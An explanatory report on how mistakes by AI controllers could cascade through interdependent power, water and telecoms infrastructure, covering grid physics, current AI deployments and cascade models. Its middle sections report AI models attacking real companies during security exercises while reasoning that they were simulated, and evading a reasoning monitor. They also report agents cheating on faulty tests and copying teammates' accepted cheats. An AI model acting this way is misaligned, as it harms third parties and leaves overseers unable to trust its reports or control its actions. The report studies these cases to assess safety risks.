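# How Local Errors by AI Controllers Could Cascade Through Interdependent Infrastructure

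## Infrastructure control and the part AI plays in it

Modern infrastructure networks depend on one another. Gas-fired power stations need pipeline gas, and some pipelines move that gas with electric compressors. Water companies pump with electricity from the grid, which also powers phone masts, railways, traffic signals and cloud data centres. Grid operators, in turn, use telecoms links to monitor and control the grid. Engineers use the term "coupling" when a component in one network depends on a component in another. Because of coupling, a fault in a substation can cut off the water supply in a town some distance away.

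A cascade is a sequence in which each failure causes further failures or makes them more likely. It may begin with a storm, a cracked insulator or a controller's decision. A controller is any person, program or AI system that changes the state of equipment, for example by opening a switch or changing a generator's output. Controllers make mistakes, and as companies give AI systems more of this work, AI will make some of them. Such accidents differ from attacks, in which an adversary deliberately picks the worst moment.

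Engineers have learned most of what they know about cascades from systems run by conventional automation and human operators. Inferring that the same lessons hold for AI controllers is safer in some cases than in others.

### How a power grid stays in balance

A grid's wires store almost no energy. Whatever customers draw at a given moment, generators, batteries and imports must supply at that moment. The scale of the task is considerable: ERCOT, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), counts about 1,250 generating units on the grid it runs for some 27 million people in Texas. (ERCOT is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which does not own the power stations but coordinates them.)

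The frequency of the current shows how well supply and demand match. North American grids run at 60 hertz and European grids at 50. Most large generators are heavy machines that spin in step with that rhythm. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up. How fast this happens follows from a short formula:

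rate of change of frequency = f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the surplus or shortfall of power, and S is the total rating of the spinning machines. H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds their stored kinetic energy could supply their full rated output.

If a 60-hertz grid has 50 gigawatts of spinning machines with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and a 1-gigawatt power station drops out, the frequency starts to fall at 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 59.3 hertz in under five seconds. At that frequency, automatic relays in Texas begin load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Other generators respond well before then, but no human operator could diagnose the loss and replace the lost power in five seconds, and grid engineers have never relied on one to do so.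 Solar panels and most batteries connect through power electronics and add no spinning mass, so a grid that relies on them has even less time to respond, unless their software compensates.

Large departures from normal frequency can damage turbines, so generators have relays that disconnect them when the frequency strays too far. Disconnecting a generator protects its turbine but also removes supply from a grid that may already be short of power.

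Operators must also keep voltage within limits, usually within five or ten percent of its nominal value. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place and needs local correction. Operators raise or lower it with generators, banks of capacitors and reactors, and transformers with adjustable ratios. Much of this work involves managing reactive power, the part of the flow that builds up electric and magnetic fields and then returns without delivering net energy. Low voltage makes some motors stall and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. High voltage can damage insulation and causes equipment to disconnect itself.

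Supply can match demand every second only if someone has planned for roughly the right demand, and these plans are sometimes wrong. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) cites the Texas cold of February 2021, when the planning figure for an extreme winter peak was 67 gigawatts and the actual peak was 69.

### Relays, SCADA and the N-1 rule

The fastest defence is the protection relay, a local device that disconnects equipment when a measured value passes a preset limit. If a tree touches a power line, current surges, the relay detects the surge, and a circuit breaker opens within about a tenth of a second. The relay acts without instructions from a control room and without information about the wider grid. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line is working as designed, even when the power from that line shifts to another line and overloads it.

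Operators monitor and control an infrastructure as a whole through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers measurements and carries commands. On a power grid, it collects voltages, flows and switch positions from substations every few seconds. Software then estimates the state of the whole grid and simulates the failure of each major component in turn. Operators use these simulations to check that the grid could survive the loss of any one of them, a rule called N-1 security. To meet it, they routinely run lines below full capacity, leaving room for the power that would shift onto them if a neighbouring line failed. After a component fails, that margin is gone, and operators must rearrange the grid, typically within half an hour, so that it could survive another loss.

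The different defences work at very different speeds.

| Time after a disturbance | What acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds | Protection relays and circuit breakers | Disconnect the equipment at fault |
| Seconds | Automatic frequency response from generators and batteries | Raises or lowers output as the frequency moves |
| Tens of seconds to minutes | A central program that adjusts generators | Brings the frequency back to normal |
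| Minutes to half an hour | Human operators and market dispatch | Start reserves, redirect flows, restore N-1 security |
| Hours | Backup batteries, fuel tanks, water towers | Keep other networks going until power returns |

Machines already do nearly everything on this list that happens in less than a minute. They have controlled grids for generations, using fixed rules that engineers can write down and test. AI changes the kind of program that does the controlling, and perhaps how far up the table automatic control reaches. Human review can be a real safeguard for a decision that takes twenty minutes, but a person can't review one that takes two seconds.

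### Four degrees of AI authority

The damage an AI system could do by mistake depends a good deal on what its output can directly affect. Forecasting is the mildest case, because no equipment moves until a person or another program acts on the forecast. ERCOT has built machine-learning tools that predict how much charge the batteries on its grid will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. Seven models each make a prediction, the tool averages them, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. The forecasts extend two hours, a day or a week ahead.

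In Texas, a conventional program sets target outputs for power stations, normally every five minutes. ERCOT traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to faulty data going into that program, and reports that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. AI did not cause these anomalies, but they suggest that a bad AI forecast fed into a similar dispatch program would affect real equipment through the output targets, even if the AI had no authority over equipment.

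An AI system may also advise an operator. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, uses one to review requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. The industry calls these outages, although customers normally keep their power. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a group of AI agents that reviews more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes. Staff used to spend about 40 hours on a day's requests. The agents flag anomalies and cite the relevant procedures, and human reviewers make the decisions.

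An AI system with more authority can change set points, the target values that a controller gives to equipment, such as a power output or a voltage, within bounds. Since around 2000, some coal plants have used neural networks to adjust a boiler's fuel and air targets within limits that engineers set beforehand, while the plant's ordinary control system does the rest. The US Energy Department helped pay for a demonstration at the Baldwin plant in Illinois in the 2000s.

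The most autonomous use of AI is closed-loop control of equipment, in which the system's commands take effect without a person approving each one. Google announced in 2018 that it had put the cooling of several data centres under this kind of AI control. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, chose the actions it predicted would use the least energy, and sent them to the site. A local control system checked each action against safety limits before carrying it out, and staff could take over at any time.

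The line between these last two cases is not sharp, because the boiler's loop is also closed if nobody approves its new fuel target. But an AI system that can start and stop the machinery can make a larger single mistake than one that can only shift a target by a few percent.

### Grid control rooms: forecasts and advice

Where, then, does AI stand on this scale today? In grid control rooms, the public statements of operators put it at forecasting and advice.

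PJM, which coordinates the grid across all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern US states, is the most explicit. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes that PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". PJM already uses an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project to review applications to connect new power stations. Khan lists further uses, from outage planning to operator training, none of which requires an AI system to issue a command.

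ERCOT was in a similar position in August 2025. Besides the forecasts, it was developing a tool to find the data errors behind odd prices. It listed large language models only as a possible way to support operators, by suggesting what to do in an emergency, including when to shed load. ERCOT also acknowledged obstacles. Much of its data was incomplete, inconsistent or hard to reach, few of its staff had training in machine learning, and security rules limited its use of cloud computing.

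California has gone further than either. In *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, Mainzer (2025), the operator's chief executive, called the maintenance tool a pilot. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the tool, has since reported that it is in production, in an account of a 2026 engineering conference panel where a California ISO representative presented the results. There is no particular reason to doubt this. There is more reason to doubt another OATI executive's claim, quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, that California would be the first state to actively manage power outages with AI. That could suggest software that restores power after a storm, whereas the tool sorts maintenance requests.

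Maintenance requests are not trivial, because the grid may lose its N-1 security before anything fails if two lines that back each other up are out of service at the same time. Human reviewers in California make the final decision and can see the evidence behind each recommendation, but they may not examine it closely after hundreds of requests. Khuhro reports the time saved but gives no figure for dangerous combinations missed. When asked about missed events, the panel recommended testing the tools against classical methods and keeping people involved as a second safeguard.

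Other tools are at an earlier stage. Kroposki points out that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms in a control room, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has built an assistant that answers plain-English questions about them. The latest version also suggests basic actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that its guardrails eliminate hallucinations, meaning confident false answers. ERCOT, however, holds that language models' probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. On the 2026 panel, a speaker from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, also warned that such models produce categories of data that do not exist and sometimes fail to follow instructions. EPRI's design may well reduce these errors, but a public demonstration of the tool is not enough to show that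 it eliminates them.

A second EPRI tool assists with engineering studies. An engineer approves a scope of work, and a group of AI agents then runs the simulations. One agent specialises in protection, and its tasks include checking that relays work together properly and updating their settings. EPRI describes this as research, and the agents work in simulation software, not on live relays. But settings from such studies do end up in relays. If using AI for these studies becomes routine, then (this is an inference) an AI error could remain unnoticed in a relay's settings for years and take effect in a tenth of a second during a fault, when no AI system is running.

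There is less evidence from outside the United States. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, surveyed organisations in 26 countries, but its question combined places where they were using AI with places where they were only considering it. Even people who worry about AI on the grid tend to describe direct control as a future possibility. In *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), which announced a National Academies workshop on the subject, Georgia Tech wrote that, as AI advances, some systems "may even be able to modify grid operations".

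### Power plants, batteries, data centres and water

Outside the control room AI probably has more authority, and the public record is worse.

Most of the recent information about AI in power plants comes from companies that are selling products or reporting their own successes. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports that the two American utilities credit AI with savings of $20 million from dispatch optimization (choosing which plants run and how hard) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. Savings on that scale suggest that the utilities act on the AI's output, but they don't show whether a person approves each change. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), a later interview with Siemens Energy, says that AI in power plants depends on trusted control and cybersecurity. This is sensible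 advice, but it comes from a supplier of control systems and doesn't show how many plants follow it.

Governments have begun to name the hazards. In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The risks listed include models that drift away from the process they describe and AI that bypasses a safety process, both of which can happen without an attacker.

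Closed-loop control is easiest to imagine with home batteries and vehicle chargers. Companies called aggregators command thousands of these devices together, as if they were one power station. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists this among the jobs for which utilities already use deep learning, along with demand response, in which customers cut their use when the grid is short of power. It does not report whether the learned model sends the commands itself or only predicts what the devices will do. Nobody can approve thousands of charging decisions one by one, so it is reasonable to infer that at least some of these loops are closed. Each device is tiny, so the worry is common-mode failure, in which one shared cause, such as a bad software update, makes many components fail at once.

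The clearest case of AI in direct control is Google's eight-year-old system for cooling its data centres. It controls equipment inside a building, but a cooling failure could still affect the grid, because a large data centre that shuts down removes a lot of electricity demand. It could also affect everyone whose software runs there. Using AI to adjust a data centre's electricity demand to suit the grid is a newer idea. Utility Dive reports that Portland General Electric, a utility in Oregon, is investing in it to connect data centres sooner.

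Water and telecoms are both highly automated, but there is no public record of how much authority AI has in either industry or how much of the automation now depends on learned models. Mobile networks have adjusted some of their own radio settings since the early years of 4G, and water pumps have responded to tank levels for far longer.

### Funded plans and a first inventory

The largest public programme in this area is the Genesis Mission, a US government effort to speed up science with AI. On 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy named 278 projects, 168 led by universities and 87 by national laboratories (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). By October, the first year's total had reached 297 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The biggest is a three-year, $60 million project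 to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. The July announcement highlights nuclear energy, minerals, chip design and fusion, and names no grid projects.

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time. Arizona State University leads one of the projects, and its team will build an AI tool for scenario planning, which is closer to forecasting than to control (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). "Manage grid operations" could mean much more than that, or only another dashboard. The teams selected in July were not guaranteed funding, because the Department kept the right to cancel negotiations with any of them. These projects are planned research,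 so they should not be counted as examples of AI running the grid.

New York has taken a different approach by ordering utilities to disclose their use of AI. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, Utility Dive reports. The order opens an inquiry and contains no findings about any utility's controls, although the article's headline called it an audit. Its definition of an AI system is usefully broad, covering predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it includes forecasting tools as well as closed-loop controllers. The utilities must also submit their AI governance policies, which the Commission will compare with accepted frameworks.

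The Commission fears that AI systems are prone to hallucinations, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness", and that the consequences could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. The uses already public sound milder. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, mentions customer service, inspections and early detection of faulty equipment. The New York Power Authority has used AI to examine drone data on vegetation near its lines. National Grid uses a system to find spare capacity for large new customers. Because companies chose to disclose these uses, a regulator has good reason to demand the full list. Utilities had until mid-November to answer, but telecoms companies were not among those required to do so.

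## How AI controllers err, alone and together

Faults inside an AI system, such as the hallucination and misconfiguration that worry New York's regulators, affect a grid only through the commands the system sends or fails to send. When a controller stops sending commands, the result is a loss of control, and the equipment stays as it is or falls back to a default. (Writers on AI safety usually use "loss of control" to mean people losing control of an AI.) When a controller keeps working but orders a harmful action, it gives a wrong command. Engineers have long planned for missing commands because communication links often fail. A wrong command is harder to plan for because it comes from an authorised sender in the right format and looks much like the thousands before it.

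*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) similarly distinguishes errors of omission, where a system fails to act when it should, from errors of commission, where it acts wrongly. It argues that the most serious weaknesses of AI in infrastructure come more from designs that did not allow for surprises than from outright malfunction. The paper gives no data on how often either kind of error occurs, but its argument fits the cases below, in most of which nothing is broken.

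### Bad readings and missing limits

Suppose that a voltage sensor freezes at 96% of the normal value. A controller set to hold the voltage at 100% moves a transformer up one step, gets the same reading back, and moves it up again. If each step adds 1.5%, seven steps take the true voltage to about 106%, past a 5% limit, and nearby equipment may start to disconnect itself. Each command was correct for the stale reading. An operator looking at the same reading sees a slightly low voltage and a controller responding to it. The operator could detect the fault by noticing that the commands have no visible effect, but would have to be looking for that.

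Conventional programs make this mistake too, as ERCOT's pricing anomalies showed. A learned controller may do better or worse because it often takes in hundreds of measurements. The good ones may outweigh a bad one, or the bad one may change the output in a way nobody can trace. Mistakes can also build up over time. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) warns that AI agents are prone to compounding errors in long, multi-step tasks, although it gives no measurements. For example, a battery controller that misjudged the charge at 6 a.m. could carry the mistake into every schedule for the rest of the day.

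An AI controller can also err with perfect data if its objective omits a physical limit. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a controller of this kind in simulation. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn a higher score. Every half hour of a simulated day, the controller decided which of 54 generators to run and how much power each should produce. The grid was a standard test model with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The score counted only operating cost.

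The controller cut costs to £1.58 million a day, compared with £2.89 million for a simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first. It also overloaded power lines in 36% of evaluations and ran short of reserve capacity in 7%. It had full information about the state of the grid, but overloads did not count against its score. Alarms would have alerted an operator to the overloads, but some missing limits would not set off an alarm. If the objective left out N-1 security, for instance, nothing would be overloaded until a component failed, and only separate software could show the problem beforehand.

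Pan and colleagues also trained a version with penalties for breaking the limits. It had no reserve shortfalls, but it overloaded lines in 6% of evaluations and cost £3.50 million a day, more than the simple rule. No sensible utility would install the cost-only version, so the more realistic danger is a limit that the designers forgot or one that changed after training.

### Conditions outside the training data

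A controller with accurate measurements and a complete objective can still err if it has never encountered a particular combination of inputs. Conditions like the Texas cold of February 2021, when demand exceeded the planning figure for an extreme winter, could cause this kind of error. The controller's response is then hard to predict. Sharma and Pursiainen write that the system may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. An operator may notice nothing at first, because a neural network produces an output for any input and does not normally flag an unusual one.

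Pan and colleagues tested both controllers with weaker lines, rated at 85% of normal, and separately with 15% higher demand. The cost-only controller's overload rate rose from 36% to 49% with the weaker lines and to 41% with the higher demand. These unfamiliar conditions raised its overload rate less than the bad objective already had. For the controller with penalties, the rate rose from 6% to 16% with the weaker lines and to 9% with the higher demand. Not all of these increases come from a failure to generalise, because weaker lines make overloads more likely under any controller. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

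Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, reports a sharper drop. On a simulated 14-bus grid, a learned controller lasted an average of 164 of 200 steps in normal conditions, but only 50 after Malik forced a line out of service. This result deserves little weight because the paper is an unfinished draft that still contains a note about replacing its figures, and its results for a much larger grid show the same type of controller lasting all 200 steps.

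*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a controller designed to detect unfamiliar situations in simulated local power networks with batteries, generators and adjustable transformers. The controller contains several copies of the neural network that predicts how well an action will turn out. The copies tend to agree about situations like those in the training data and disagree about others, so Zhang used their disagreement as a warning signal.

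The tests included sensor noise, surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power and real household demand from London that was absent from the training data. Disagreement rose a little in mildly unusual conditions and much more with heavy noise or the London data. Days with more disagreement tended to have higher costs and more broken limits. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar days, the best version gave a false alarm on about 6% of ordinary ones. Three standard statistical methods did almost as well, so the idea does not depend on Zhang's design.

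Such a detector would probably miss the errors in the previous section, though this is an inference. A controller with a bad objective can overload a line even when conditions are familiar and all its copies agree. A sensor frozen at a plausible value also produces readings that look familiar.

### A live system treated as a test

Engineers normally test a controller on a simulator before connecting it to equipment. In a simulator, it is reasonable to open a circuit breaker to see what happens. Suppose someone has left a connection to the real grid open. The controller receives real measurements, is falsely told that they are simulated, and issues commands that would have been harmless in a test. The operator sees real equipment moving in response to valid commands, while the controller's log records the events as a test.

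The best evidence about this mistake comes from cybersecurity. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told to break into a fictional target and that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. It recognised that the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise. Another model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

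Anthropic at first said that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The later assessment partly withdrew this explanation. When researchers edited the record of the most serious incident to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes this as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing with its task.

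These incidents are limited evidence of how AI controllers would behave in infrastructure. The models were instructed to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, whereas a program that charges batteries has no such instructions. A scan of about 481 million transcripts also found no other incidents as severe. But someone could accidentally connect a test to live equipment anywhere, and the incidents suggest that telling an AI system about its surroundings is a poor substitute for disconnecting it from that equipment. Monitoring the system's reasoning may not be enough either. A new monitor that Anthropic tried out missed the most serious incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

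### One fault at a thousand sites

A single wrong command at a small site rarely threatens a grid. The danger grows when many sites go wrong together.

Imagine a company that runs 1,000 battery sites, each supplying 2 megawatts (MW). Suppose that each site has a 1% chance of an error that takes its supply off the grid. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 20 MW. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the loss typically strays from that average, is

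2 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 6.3 MW

The loss will nearly always be between 5 and 40 MW, and the chance that it reaches 60 MW is less than one in a million. Losses this small would barely affect a large grid.

If the sites instead share one fault, so that either all of them fail or none do, the expected loss is still 20 MW, but there is a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing 2,000 MW. Comparing only average losses would miss this difference between the two fleets. If each monthly software update carries the 1% risk, the chance of at least one total failure in a year is about 11%.

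Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between errors at any two sites, the standard deviation becomes

2 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ))

A correlation of 0.01 raises it from 6.3 to about 21 MW, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 63 MW. With this many sites, a small amount of shared error can outweigh all the independent errors combined.

Whether a grid could absorb the loss of 2,000 MW depends on its size. Operators keep enough fast reserves to cover the largest sudden loss of supply they consider credible, usually the loss of one or two big power stations or an undersea cable.

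| Grid | Approximate sudden loss of supply it plans for |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 500 MW |
| Great Britain | 1,800 MW |
| Texas | 2,800 MW |
| Continental Europe | 3,000 MW |

The shared fault would exceed the loss that Great Britain plans for and be four times what Ireland plans for. Texas and continental Europe should cope if nothing else has gone wrong at the same time. This assumes the batteries merely stop, but a wrong command could make them switch from supplying 2 MW each to drawing 2 MW each. The grid would then lose 2,000 MW of supply and gain 2,000 MW of demand, a swing of 4,000 MW, which is more than any grid in the table plans for.

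N-1 security offers little protection here, because a 2 MW site is too small to count as a major component. The simulations will not show the risk unless somebody includes the whole fleet as a single component.

### Shared software and shared data

Common-mode failures like this one do not require AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. That was mostly a loss of control, because the machines stopped working. An update to a shared AI model could instead leave every site running but giving the same wrong command. The operator would see many unrelated sites change their behaviour within minutes, with no local fault at any of them.

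Germany found a common-mode problem in its solar panels before it caused a blackout. Its rules had once required small solar systems to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above normal. This was harmless while such systems were rare. By about 2010, Germans had installed so many that a modest rise in frequency on a sunny day could have disconnected far more generation than the 3,000 MW loss that continental Europe plans for. The government eventually ordered a refit of several hundred thousand systems. Testing them individually would not have revealed the problem, because each one worked as the rules required.

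Using different models at different sites reduces this risk, but not if they rely on the same data. If a price feed wrongly reports that electricity is almost free, battery controllers from five competing companies may all start charging at once. Every controller is working properly, and each company's log shows a sensible response to the price, but the grid operator sees a surge in demand that no forecast predicted. Similarly, averaging seven forecasting models, as ERCOT does, helps with errors in individual models but would not correct an error in data that all seven use.

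### Controllers that react to one another

Controllers can also err collectively without faulty parts, bad data or shared software. Xing and Lin point out that AI agents can produce harmful results as a group even when each behaves as intended, partly because feedback loops can amplify small effects.

A little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that several controllers measure the same voltage at the same moment, and each tries to correct a fraction k of the error. With N controllers, the error at the next step is

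new error = (1 − N × k) × old error

If the voltage is 10 volts too low and one controller corrects half the error each time, the shortfall shrinks to 5 volts and then to 2.5. With three such controllers, the voltage overshoots to 5 volts too high, then falls to 2.5 volts too low, and eventually settles. With five, it rises to 15 volts too high, then drops to 22.5 volts too low, and the swings keep growing until equipment disconnects. The swings die away only if N × k is less than 2, where N is the number of controllers and k is the fraction of the error each one corrects.

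Each of these controllers would pass if tested alone. When they run together, the operator would see the voltage swing back and forth, even though every controller's log would show it responding correctly to the latest reading. Delays make the swings worse, because each controller may then be correcting an error that no longer exists.

Grid engineers know this problem well, and can make each device respond more gently or make some respond later than others. Learned controllers complicate this because they may have no single number k that an engineer can look up and reduce. A company could also make a stable group unstable by adding a few sites, without changing any software. These are inferences from the arithmetic, but *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) similarly warns that voltages can leave their limits when devices at many points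 on a network charge or discharge at once.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents built on language models can also influence one another by reading and copying one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, using designs and analyses fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

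In Vaid's experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether each one had been accepted. Among agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid merely told lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

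An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, but once the system had accepted one, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. It also depended on the model. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

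These results bear only indirectly on infrastructure. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating on a test is also different from misjudging a voltage, and a battery controller has little need to read its neighbours' code. The closest parallel is probably the group of AI agents that EPRI is developing for engineering studies. If agents like these kept a shared record of relay settings that had passed an automatic check, a setting that passed for the wrong reason might become a template for many others. Vaid's experiments didn't test this, but it would be easy to test before anyone relied on such a record.

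### The CSIRO account of cascade risk

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) brings several of these mechanisms together. It is a "systematization of knowledge", a type of literature review, by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They define cross-system cascade risk as the possibility that a local failure, security breach or bad decision involving AI spreads into other infrastructure systems through technical connections, shared information, organisations, services or supply chains.

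They describe four ways AI could contribute to cascading failures. It could add software links to the physical ones that already connect infrastructures, and make failures spread too fast for people to respond. Many operators could depend on one model. AI systems meant to protect equipment could also reinforce one another's reactions and make a disturbance worse. In one scenario they sketch, a corrupted forecast leads to a dispatch error, relays disconnect equipment, and several systems lose service.

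On the paper's own evidence, very little of this has been observed. Of the 226 sources it reviews, 157 bear on new AI capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 on how failures spread between systems. The paper calls the evidence on spreading "comparatively sparse" and attributes this to the difficulty of observing such cascades. To support the four mechanisms, it cites a 2001 classification of links between infrastructures, a paper on military cyber agents and several works on AI agents and energy networks. It names no outage that began with an AI controller's mistake. Its most detailed example, in which an AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, is hypothetical. Like much of the paper, the example involves an attacker.

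Still, some of the four mechanisms have stronger support than others. The CrowdStrike failure and the German solar rules show that shared software and settings can affect huge numbers of devices at once, and it is a small step to infer that shared AI models could do the same. Basic control theory supports the idea that protective systems could reinforce one another, though no AI incident has yet demonstrated it.

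The argument about speed is weaker, at least for electricity. Thapa and colleagues contrast fast AI-driven failures with physical ones that spread over hours and leave operators time to respond. But relays already act faster than people can, so a grid can fail quickly without AI. The argument is stronger for water and gas, where full tanks and pipeline pressure usually give operators several hours. An AI controller that drained those reserves by mistake could use up that time before anyone noticed.

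## How one failure spreads through a single network

Large grids often lose power lines, but the outages usually don't spread. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) analyzes 14 years of records from a North American utility whose lines tripped automatically about twice a day. It groups the outages into 6,687 episodes, starting a new one whenever an hour passed without an outage. In 84% of the episodes, the outages stopped after the first burst. Researchers use four kinds of model to study how the rest spread, and a wrong command would play a different part in each.

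### Contagion between neighbours

In the simplest account, failure spreads from neighbour to neighbour, like a disease. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each node a threshold between 0 and 1, and the node fails once at least that fraction of its neighbours has failed. With a threshold of 0.25, a node with four neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, but a node with ten neighbours doesn't fail until three have failed.

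Watts calls a node vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. A small failure can spread across a large random network only if the vulnerable nodes link up into a cluster that runs through it, which happens when

Σ k(k − 1) × ρₖ × pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρₖ is the fraction of those nodes that are vulnerable, z is the average number of neighbours, and the sum runs over every value of k.

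An extra link gives a failure another route, but it also makes the nodes at both ends less likely to fail when one neighbour does, because that neighbour is now a smaller fraction of the total. Networks with very few or very many links therefore resist large cascades, while those in between are vulnerable. Watts found that near the upper end of this vulnerable range, nearly all shocks die out immediately, but a rare one causes almost the whole network to fail. A long record of harmless failures in such a network would therefore give little warning of a large cascade.

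Watts's model leaves out the flow of power, which is a serious omission for a grid. A substation does not fail because a quarter of its neighbours have failed. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) compared a contagion model with a physical one and found that the contagion model made the grid look sturdier than it was. Watts was mainly describing people who watch one another before adopting a fad or a technology. The model may therefore suit AI agents that copy one another, like those in Vaid's experiments, better than it suits the equipment they control, though this is an inference.

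### Spare capacity and overload

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, put load at the centre. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's normal load L is the number of these paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where α is the spare margin. A node with α = 0.2 can carry 20% more than usual. When a node fails, its traffic takes new paths, any node pushed above its capacity fails too, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

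The outcome depends heavily on which node fails first. In networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few hubs had far more links than the rest, removing the most heavily loaded node at α = 0.2 cut off more than 3,000 others, while removing a random node usually did little. In a network where every node had three links, no large cascade occurred even at α = 0.05.

Motter and Lai were writing about attacks, and their results for random failures are only partly reassuring about accidents caused by AI controllers, because these controllers' errors would not fall on nodes at random. Operators have most reason to automate big power stations and busy substations, so a wrong command would probably hit an important node more often than a random equipment fault would.

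Motter and Lai also tried the model on a map of the western US grid with 4,941 nodes. Removing one heavily loaded node left less than half the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. A real grid with N-1 security, which is run to withstand the loss of any single component, is unlikely to fail this way. The model probably overstates the damage because it assumes that power follows the shortest path, when electricity flows along every available path at once.

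### Rerouting by physical law

Power-flow models calculate how electricity divides among those paths. If line A fails, the new flow on any other line B is

new flow on B = old flow on B + s × old flow on A

where s is the share of A's power that shifts to B. The share follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. It can be negative, in which case the failure relieves B.

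Suppose three identical lines run side by side from a power station to a city, and each can carry 100 MW. The city draws 240 MW, so each line carries 80 MW. If one line trips, the load on each of the other two rises to 120 MW, so they trip too and the city loses its supply. If the city draws only 190 MW, losing one line leaves 95 MW on each of the others, and they stay in service.

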